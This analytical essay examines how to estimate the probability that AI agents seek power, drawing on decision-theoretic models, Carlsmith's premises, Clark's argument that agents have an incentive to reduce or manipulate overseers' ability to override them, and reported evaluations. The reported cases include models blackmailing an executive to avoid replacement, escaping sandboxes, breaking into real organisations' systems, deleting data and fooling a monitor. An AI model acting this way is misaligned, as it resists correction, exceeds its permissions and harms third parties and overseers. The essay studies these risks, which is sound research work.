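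How people treat the agent matters too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that assuming more about the environment can strengthen the case for convergence. For example, people might constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the product of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In the model, such treatment lowers s. Cappelen and colleagues would estimate separately how likely an AI is to seek power, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

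Greater capability raises p, which makes a bid more attractive. It may also raise s, since a more capable agent can achieve more of what it wants without taking anything over. Which effect is larger depends on the goal. An agent that wants to cure diseases could get most of what it wants by working in a hospital, but one that wants to cover the Moon in solar panels probably needs more cooperation than people would give it.

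The assumption that failure is worth 0 also matters. If failure is worth f, the agent bids for power when p exceeds (s − f)/(1 − f). At s = 0.9, it needs a 90% chance of success if failure would leave it with nothing, 50% if it would keep 0.8, and about 9% if it would keep 0.89. If nobody would notice an attempt, an agent would lose almost nothing by failing, so nearly every agent would try, including the satisfied ones. Detecting attempts quickly can therefore matter as much as making them less likely to succeed.

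An agent may also be able to wait. If its chance of success will rise from 10% to 50% next year and it loses nothing by waiting, then in the model it does not bid for power today, however little it values the status quo. A forecaster who sees agents behave well while their odds are poor would then learn almost nothing about how they will behave when the odds improve.

### Aversion to power

So far we have assumed that the agent cares only about the possible outcomes of a bid for power. It might also dislike the act of taking power, as most people dislike robbery. Tarsney's ignorant forecaster has no more reason to expect an aversion to the act than an attraction to it, so the two possibilities might seem to cancel out.

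Opposite feelings about power don't cancel in general. Suppose half of agents dislike bidding for power and subtract 0.5 from the value of a bid, while the other half enjoy it and add 0.5. At a 10% chance of success, the first half never bid, and the second half bid whenever s is below 0.6. If s follows Beta(9,1), the overall probability of a bid rises from one in a billion to about one in 200. If s follows Beta(1,9), it falls from 61% to 50%. Strong feelings that are evenly divided move every forecast towards one half. If bids were extremely rare under the prior, adding these feelings makes power-seeking much more likely, because nearly all the bids now come from agents that like power for its own sake.

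Training gives a reason to expect more agents to have the aversion than the attraction, because developers penalise agents for exceeding their permissions and human writing contains much disapproval of people who seize power. If 99% of agents had the aversion and 1% had the attraction, the probability of a bid would be about 1% under Beta(1,9), 0.6% with s uniform and 0.01% under Beta(9,1). With this split, the share of agents with the attraction limits the probability more than the prior over s does, since changing the prior changes the probability by a factor of only about 100.

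But training could also make agents more inclined to seek power, since agents that work around obstacles often complete more tasks. Clark's *The Veto Variable* cites an earlier study in which language models expressed stronger desires for power and self-preservation as they grew larger and received more training from human feedback. An aversion to seeking power can also be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to change its own permissions may still be willing to make itself impossible to replace, which would give it power without breaking any rule.

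### When power comes at other people's expense

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept any toppings one of them suggests. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Gallow likewise sees no reason to think that Sia's power and humanity's must be zero-sum if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends.

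Tarsney thinks power must become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer. This is clearest for power that doesn't depend on others' goodwill. If an agent can guarantee a 95% chance of staying switched on whatever its operators do, they can have at most a 5% chance of switching it off. Control over shutdown is therefore rivalrous. Knowledge mostly isn't, since an agent can learn chemistry without reducing what anyone else knows. Computing capacity lies in between, because an agent can either build more or take what others are using. A forecast that treats these as one kind of power will overstate or understate the danger to people, depending on which kind is easiest to get.

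Having many rivals reduces the prize for a risky bid, which supports Tarsney's expectation that convergence predicts less in such a world. If a successful bid is worth only 0.6 because others keep most of their influence, an agent with a 50% chance of success bids when s is below 0.3. If s is uniformly distributed, the probability that the agent bids falls from 50% to 30%.

Rivals also make the status quo less safe, which Tarsney doesn't discuss. Suppose there is an even chance that a competitor will take over if the agent holds back, leaving it with nothing. Not bidding is then worth only half of s. If a bid has a 50% chance of winning the full prize of 1, practically every agent bids, even under Beta(9,1), compared with 0.2% without the competitor. Having many rivals therefore restrains agents when they all expect the competition to last, but it can encourage them to bid when they expect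 somebody to win soon.

Cappelen and colleagues find it hard to say whether people would be safer with many AI systems or one dominant system. In their simplest model of the first case, the systems bargain with one another, and people end up with roughly the fraction of resources held by systems that share human values. A cautious person would prefer a guaranteed fraction of the resources to an equal chance of getting all of them under a single system. But the systems might fight instead, or the hostile ones might be able to destroy humanity despite the friendly ones. Deterrence works only between parties of roughly comparable strength, so even a stable balance among AI systems might not protect people who can't deter any of them.

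### An incentive without a prior over goals

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark reaches a general conclusion about power in a different way, starting from the fact that people can override an AI agent. Let v be the probability that they do so, and L the agent's average loss if they do. The agent's expected loss from being overridden is then v × L, so it would do better if v were smaller and everything else stayed the same. This holds for every goal of a certain kind, so we don't need to know how probable each of those goals is.

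The argument is valid, but its conditions are demanding. The agent's goal must take time to achieve, and achieving it must not depend on people's welfare. The agent must also see no benefit in being corrected. This excludes an agent that is unsure what its goal should be and treats a person's decision to stop it as evidence about that goal. It also excludes an agent that is sure of its goal but expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes. The probability that the argument applies to a real agent depends on how goals and beliefs are distributed among real agents, so estimating it still requires a prior over those goals and beliefs.

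An incentive also doesn't determine what the agent does. Clark compares complying with making oneself indispensable, influencing the overseers or removing them. The gain from any of these over complying is

(chance it works × loss avoided) − cost − (chance it provokes an override × extra loss)

Suppose an agent would lose 0.5 on average if overridden, and a campaign to influence its overseers works half the time and removes four-fifths of the threat. The agent loses 0.001 by running the campaign, which also has a 10% chance of provoking an override that loses it 0.6. If the agent originally faced a 40% chance of being overridden, the campaign leaves it 0.039 better off on average. If the chance was 2%, the campaign leaves it 0.056 worse off, so it complies. In both cases the agent has an incentive to reduce the threat of being overridden. Clark accepts this, but says that when an agent is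 well-behaved and its overseers have little reason to intervene, the incentive exists but doesn't change what the agent does.

His more useful result is that a goal defined by human welfare rules out getting rid of humanity, but doesn't obviously rule out manipulating the few people who can override the agent, if the agent thinks everyone else would benefit. The goal would rule this out if it also valued people's informed control over the agent. A prior that counted every benevolent agent as harmless would miss this kind of manipulation.

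Clark also gave the premises to eight leading language models from different developers, without naming the theory. Six of them derived the full argument, including the incentive to reduce the chance or effect of an override, in most of their runs. Clark didn't test whether the models would act on the argument.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

If nothing singles out one prior, a forecaster can take every prior that the evidence doesn't exclude, calculate the probability of power-seeking under each, and report the lowest and highest results. With the three priors over s in the table, the probability that an agent makes a bid for power ranges from 0.2% to 99.8% if the bid has a 50% chance of success, and from one in a billion to 61% if it has a 10% chance.

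Tarsney's theorems already work this way. For the choice between the veto and the push, his conditions allow almost any probability from 0 to 1.

A wide range of probabilities can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a bid for power that would do $1 billion of damage whether or not it succeeded. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of a bid is above 0.1%. If a bid has an even chance of success, all three priors give a probability above that threshold, so people who disagree about the agent's goals can agree to buy the safeguard. If the chance of success is 10%, the range includes probabilities above and below 0.1%, so the decision depends on which prior is used.

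Someone who won't choose among the priors may still be willing to limit their weights. If they give at least 1% to Beta(1,9) and split the rest in any way between the other two, the probability of a bid in the second case is at least 0.6%, which again justifies the safeguard. It is enough to think that dissatisfied agents aren't extremely unlikely, because the safeguard costs little compared with the damage. If it cost $300 million, the same 1% minimum wouldn't settle whether it was justified.

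Sometimes one end of the range is enough. Cappelen and colleagues add up the main ways humanity might survive powerful AI, and they accept that this gives an upper bound on the risk because they may have missed some of those ways. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away. The estimate is fairly reliable if the list includes the important reasons, even if it leaves out others. A low enough upper bound can show that a risk is acceptable, but showing that a precaution is worthwhile requires a lower bound.

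The situation factor can put an upper bound on the probability of a bid for power even when nobody knows anything about the agent's goals. If an agent will have a real opportunity to make a bid in at most one deployment in 2,000, the probability of a bid is at most 0.05% per deployment, even if every agent would take the opportunity. This is below the 0.1% at which the $1 million safeguard pays for itself if the company must buy it separately for each deployment. The bound holds only if the company has counted the opportunities the agent could create for itself.

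## Whether measurement or expert judgement can supply the probability

A company that has counted its agents' opportunities to seize power still doesn't know how many the agents would take. It could ask well-informed people for estimates or watch what agents do. Either might let it avoid choosing a prior over goals.

### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith tried to judge the probability directly. He split the argument for catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

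| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand what power would bring them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
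| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He described it as "highly-unstable", and the multiplication helps to explain why. The product would be 12.7% if every premise were ten percentage points more likely, with the last one capped at 100%, and 1.6% if every premise were ten points less likely.

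The estimates also depend on when they were made. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for seeking power that concern planning and motivation. Setting the first two premises to 100% and keeping his other 2021 figures nearly doubles the estimate, to 9.9%, without any change of view about what AI systems want.

Other people have estimated the same premises. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, solicited reviews of his report in which Tarsney put the overall risk at 3.5%, Thorstad at 0.00002%, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares at more than 77%. The highest of these estimates is nearly four million times the lowest, although all three reviewers had read the same report. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, later worked through the premises for the firm Good Judgment and reached a lower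 figure than Carlsmith's.

The six premises only partly help to locate such disagreements, because the fourth combines how many systems there are, what situations they meet, what they want and what they do about it. Two forecasters could both put it at about 65% for different reasons. One might expect 1,000 deployments, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a disaster, which makes at least one disaster 63% likely. The other might think all the systems will share one set of goals, with a 65% chance that those goals are dangerous. If developers then deploy ten times as many systems, the first forecaster should move to almost 100% and the second should stay at 65%, a difference that nobody could predict from their original answers.

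### When going rogue would pay

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that people often leave the idea of instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did too in some earlier work. He sets out three groups of conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to make plans, its plans must drive its behaviour, it must be coherent enough to carry them out, and it must consider a plan that involves going rogue. The second group concerns motivation. The AI must care about some result in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

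The third group concerns incentives, which must make going rogue the better choice overall. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad failure would be.

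He gives no numbers for these, but they fit easily into the model of a risky bid for power. If she values her present life at 0.7, a rich life on the run at 0.9 and failure at 0, and subtracts 0.1 for having to lie and steal, then at even odds the theft is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.35. That is less than 0.7, so she stays honest. At a 90% chance of success the theft is worth 0.71, slightly more than her present life, so she steals.

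Carlsmith expects AI developers to build agents that roughly meet the conditions on agency and motivation, because useful assistants need most of the same qualities. He finds the case for the incentive conditions much less clear. That case is simplest for an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can probably find a route it doesn't object to, so it only has to prefer having taken over to its best alternative. For any weaker AI, a forecaster has to weigh all four of the employee's considerations, and Carlsmith's framework doesn't provide estimates for them.

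### Asking models and tempting them

Researchers can try to measure an AI's preferences by asking about them. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes described in text, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently, so a utility function described their choices better. If the same utilities governed what a model did as an agent, a forecaster could look up the model's equivalent of Maria's 0.6 instead of guessing. But a model gives up nothing by picking one sentence over another, so its answers may not predict its actions. GPT-4o's reply to Thorstad about curing cancer raised the same doubt.

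Other researchers give models a task and an opportunity to misbehave. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained directly by reinforcement learning are more prone to instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model that was supposed to make money also tried to copy itself.

The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several other developers' models did so in about 80%. Direct instructions not to do such things often failed to prevent them. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

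This looks like self-preservation, one of the means on Bostrom's list. But Anthropic had built a situation in which the model had a motive, a secret to exploit and few other ways to keep its position. The study therefore estimates P(power-seeking act given goal and situation) for one very unusual situation, averaged over whatever goals the models had.

Later models have made this kind of test harder to interpret. Anthropic declined to report full results from a similar set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage the software developer Simon Willison quotes from the model's system card (the document published at its release). The model often stated that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies.

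Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But in a 2026 follow-up using other simulated deployments, it described agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf. Some of these agents went against the user's instructions and acted on motives of their own, such as protecting another model.

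### Incidents on real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A longer assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. In all four, the model was attempting an exercise to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the environment.

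Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It also got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine.

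In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Models had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a token or a payment, and got around the limits on one of their own tools. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, intended for the Philadelphia police. The site's records had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its October report to "persistence", meaning that when a model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

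The cybersecurity incidents don't give a usable estimate of P(power-seeking act given goal and situation). The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which a model had real internet access and couldn't finish its task by permitted means, and neither of Anthropic's two review totals gives that number. The first three incidents came from six runs among about 141,000 that Anthropic reviewed, or one in 23,500. After widening its search to 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no others as severe beyond the fourth incident, which makes seven runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a great many transcripts that offered no comparable opportunity.

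### Power or recklessness

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It concluded that they were reckless and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had reached a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It wrote then that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

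The strongest evidence for this diagnosis comes from Anthropic's replays of parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes. In the original version, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years only reduced this to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model seems to have treated whatever it could reach as part of the exercise until it saw a notice or instruction to the contrary. Opus 4.6's attempts to quit also support this diagnosis, since an agent that wanted access for some later purpose would have had little reason to give up.

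Mythos 5 is a harder case. It kept going when Anthropic made the signs of a real environment clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found weak evidence that such statements sometimes didn't match the model's internal state. Because written reasoning doesn't always show why a model acts as it does, the fact that Mythos 5 stated no further goal is only moderate evidence that it had none.

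An agent can be both reckless and power-seeking. Instrumental convergence doesn't require it to want power for its own sake. During its incident, Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, which it needed for the package. It sought resources as a means to a trivial goal, much as Bostrom predicted. The incidents therefore lend some support to the claim that agents pursue useful means. They offer much less support for Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the models sought access to finish an exercise, and finishing it wouldn't have required disempowering anyone.

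The distinction matters for forecasting because the two tendencies should appear in different circumstances. A reckless agent takes a forbidden route whenever its task is blocked and that route is open, including in tests. An agent with long-term plans of its own has reason to behave well until its chances of success improve. The incidents of 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about recklessness but very little about whether any model has such plans.

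### What a test rate leaves out

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise and ran several models through them. It also tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, when they couldn't finish a coding task inside it.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
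| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs of the exercise, sampling error is a minor problem. The 95% interval around Mythos 5's rate is roughly 76% to 88%. But the two columns rank the models differently, and Mythos 5.1 has a rate of 33% in one and zero in the other. Neither figure measures the model's general willingness to cross boundaries.

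Anthropic also chose the scenarios because they resembled known failures, and an automated auditor adjusted each run to draw out bad behaviour. The original incidents differed from ordinary use too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in the first three were intentionally running without cyber safeguards. Anthropic doesn't know how often conditions like those in the simulated exercise arise in ordinary use. If they arise in one deployment in 100,000, the probability of a severely harmful act of this kind is 0.0008% per deployment at Mythos 5's rate. If they arise in one in 1,000, it is 0.08%. That hundredfold difference comes from P(situation), while replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 changes the result by a factor of only 2.5.

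Models may also recognise a test, which could bias the result in either direction. In the 2025 study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it stated that the situation was a test. That suggests tests understate the danger. In the 2026 exercise the pattern was reversed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they stated that the environment was simulated, and Mythos 5 only when it treated either the environment or the people in it as fake. The models were right that they were in a simulation, which suggests the test overstates the danger. But in the real Mythos 5 incident, the model made the same claim and was wrong. A forecaster therefore can't apply one standard correction for test recognition to all of these results.

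Changes in training can greatly alter the rates. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some tasks designed to teach the model to accept failure and one without. It released the second, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In another simulated attack, none of eight released models went after the target, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Thorstad asked why anyone should think an agent could easily have had different values. For some tendencies, results like these provide an answer that reshuffling cannot, because they compare agents that a developer actually trained.

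### No cases in a thousand trials

If a model never seeks power in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would still have no cases in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 cases. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million independent trials without power-seeking.

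Assuming that the trials are independent can make the upper bound too low. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 100 repetitions each of ten scenarios, and a given scenario either always triggers the behaviour or never does. Repeating a scenario then adds no information, and seeing no such behaviour in ten scenarios gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of scenarios that would trigger it. The tests that Anthropic chose not to report for Haiku 4.5 were variants of only three core scenarios, for which the same calculation gives 63%.

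Records of ordinary use supply far larger samples. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. That could still be nearly 100 detected cases per million completions, and a monitor may miss others. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. The reasoning had apparently led the monitor, itself a language model, to treat everything as simulated.

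### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and this is the chance that a response shows the behaviour being tested for. Most elicitation probabilities are tiny. The danger in a large deployment comes mainly from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include prompts with even higher ones.

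The method relies on a regularity in those extremes. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues expect −log Q(n) to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate that factor from the ten highest values in the test and extrapolate to larger n. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 exceeds 0.1% and one in 1,000 exceeds 1%. Then −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2 in base 10, and each further tenfold increase in n should shrink it by a third of its remaining value.

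| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts and found none that triggered the behaviour much more than 1% of the time could still expect some prompts to trigger it 25% of the time once a million were in use.

To apply this to power-seeking, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions with which a developer adapts a model to a particular product. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power, keep it running or move its data elsewhere. From tests with 100 to 1,000 system prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer that any prompt would produce in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or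 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half. Their forecasts of how common such prompts would be were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data.

An error of that size is tolerable if we would otherwise know nothing about the rate. But Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, with prompts from the same source. They also warn that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect what a model does in open-ended work. A forecast for billions of uses would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked. If users start giving the model new kinds of work, the forecast will also be based on the wrong prompts.

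More recent methods try to measure small probabilities without such a long extrapolation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each response by how much less likely the original is to produce it. If the copy misbehaves in 20% of its responses, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's rate is 0.01%. The method can estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 responses from the original would usually include no misbehaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) has a similar aim for agents. Both methods estimate the probability for a given input.

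Neither method determines which inputs a model will receive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates probabilities across a whole distribution of prompts, and tested 12 models for excessive use of computing resources. The distribution has to be specified in advance, so the forecaster must again supply P(situation). A method that scores single responses will also miss an agent that gains power through many steps that each look harmless.

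### From measured rates to goals

Developers combine such measurements with judgement and report the result in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through a chain of claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If those phrases mean 1% and 60%, the probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.3%. Anthropic (2026) had called alignment risk "very low" in its system card for Mythos 5. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings then rose from "very low" to "low". A forecaster can infer from this the direction in which Anthropic's view moved, but not how far.

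Measurements can also update an explicit prior. In the model of a risky bid for power, an agent bids when its chance of success exceeds s. With equal weight on the uniform, Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1) priors over s, the probability that an agent would bid with a 90% chance of success is 76% before any test. If testers then offer it a bid with a lower chance of success and it declines, that probability falls.

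| Chance of success in the bid it declined | Probability that it would bid at 90% |
|---|---|
| No test | 76% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 33% |

An agent's refusal of a poor gamble is weak evidence of what it would do with a good one. Repeating the 10% offer a thousand times wouldn't help, because an agent with fixed goals would decline every time for the same reason. The most informative tests offer the agent an opportunity close to the one that worries the forecaster, but these are also the hardest to make convincing. If there is a 90% chance that the agent recognises the test and declines for that reason alone, even its refusal of the 80% offer lowers the forecast only from 76% to 75%.

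Applying the result to a more capable agent requires two more assumptions. One is about how much the added capability raises the agent's chance of success and how much it raises s. The other is that the agent's goals resemble those of the agent that was tested. If there is a 50% chance that training gives the more capable agent entirely new goals drawn from the same prior, the 33% in the last row rises to 55%.

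Selection models of motivation might eventually estimate that chance, though Thorstad's call for substantive assumptions about training applies here too. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the four Claude 4 models took severely harmful actions in 21% to 39% of runs. A forecast that Mythos 5 would fall in that range would have been wrong by more than 40 percentage points.
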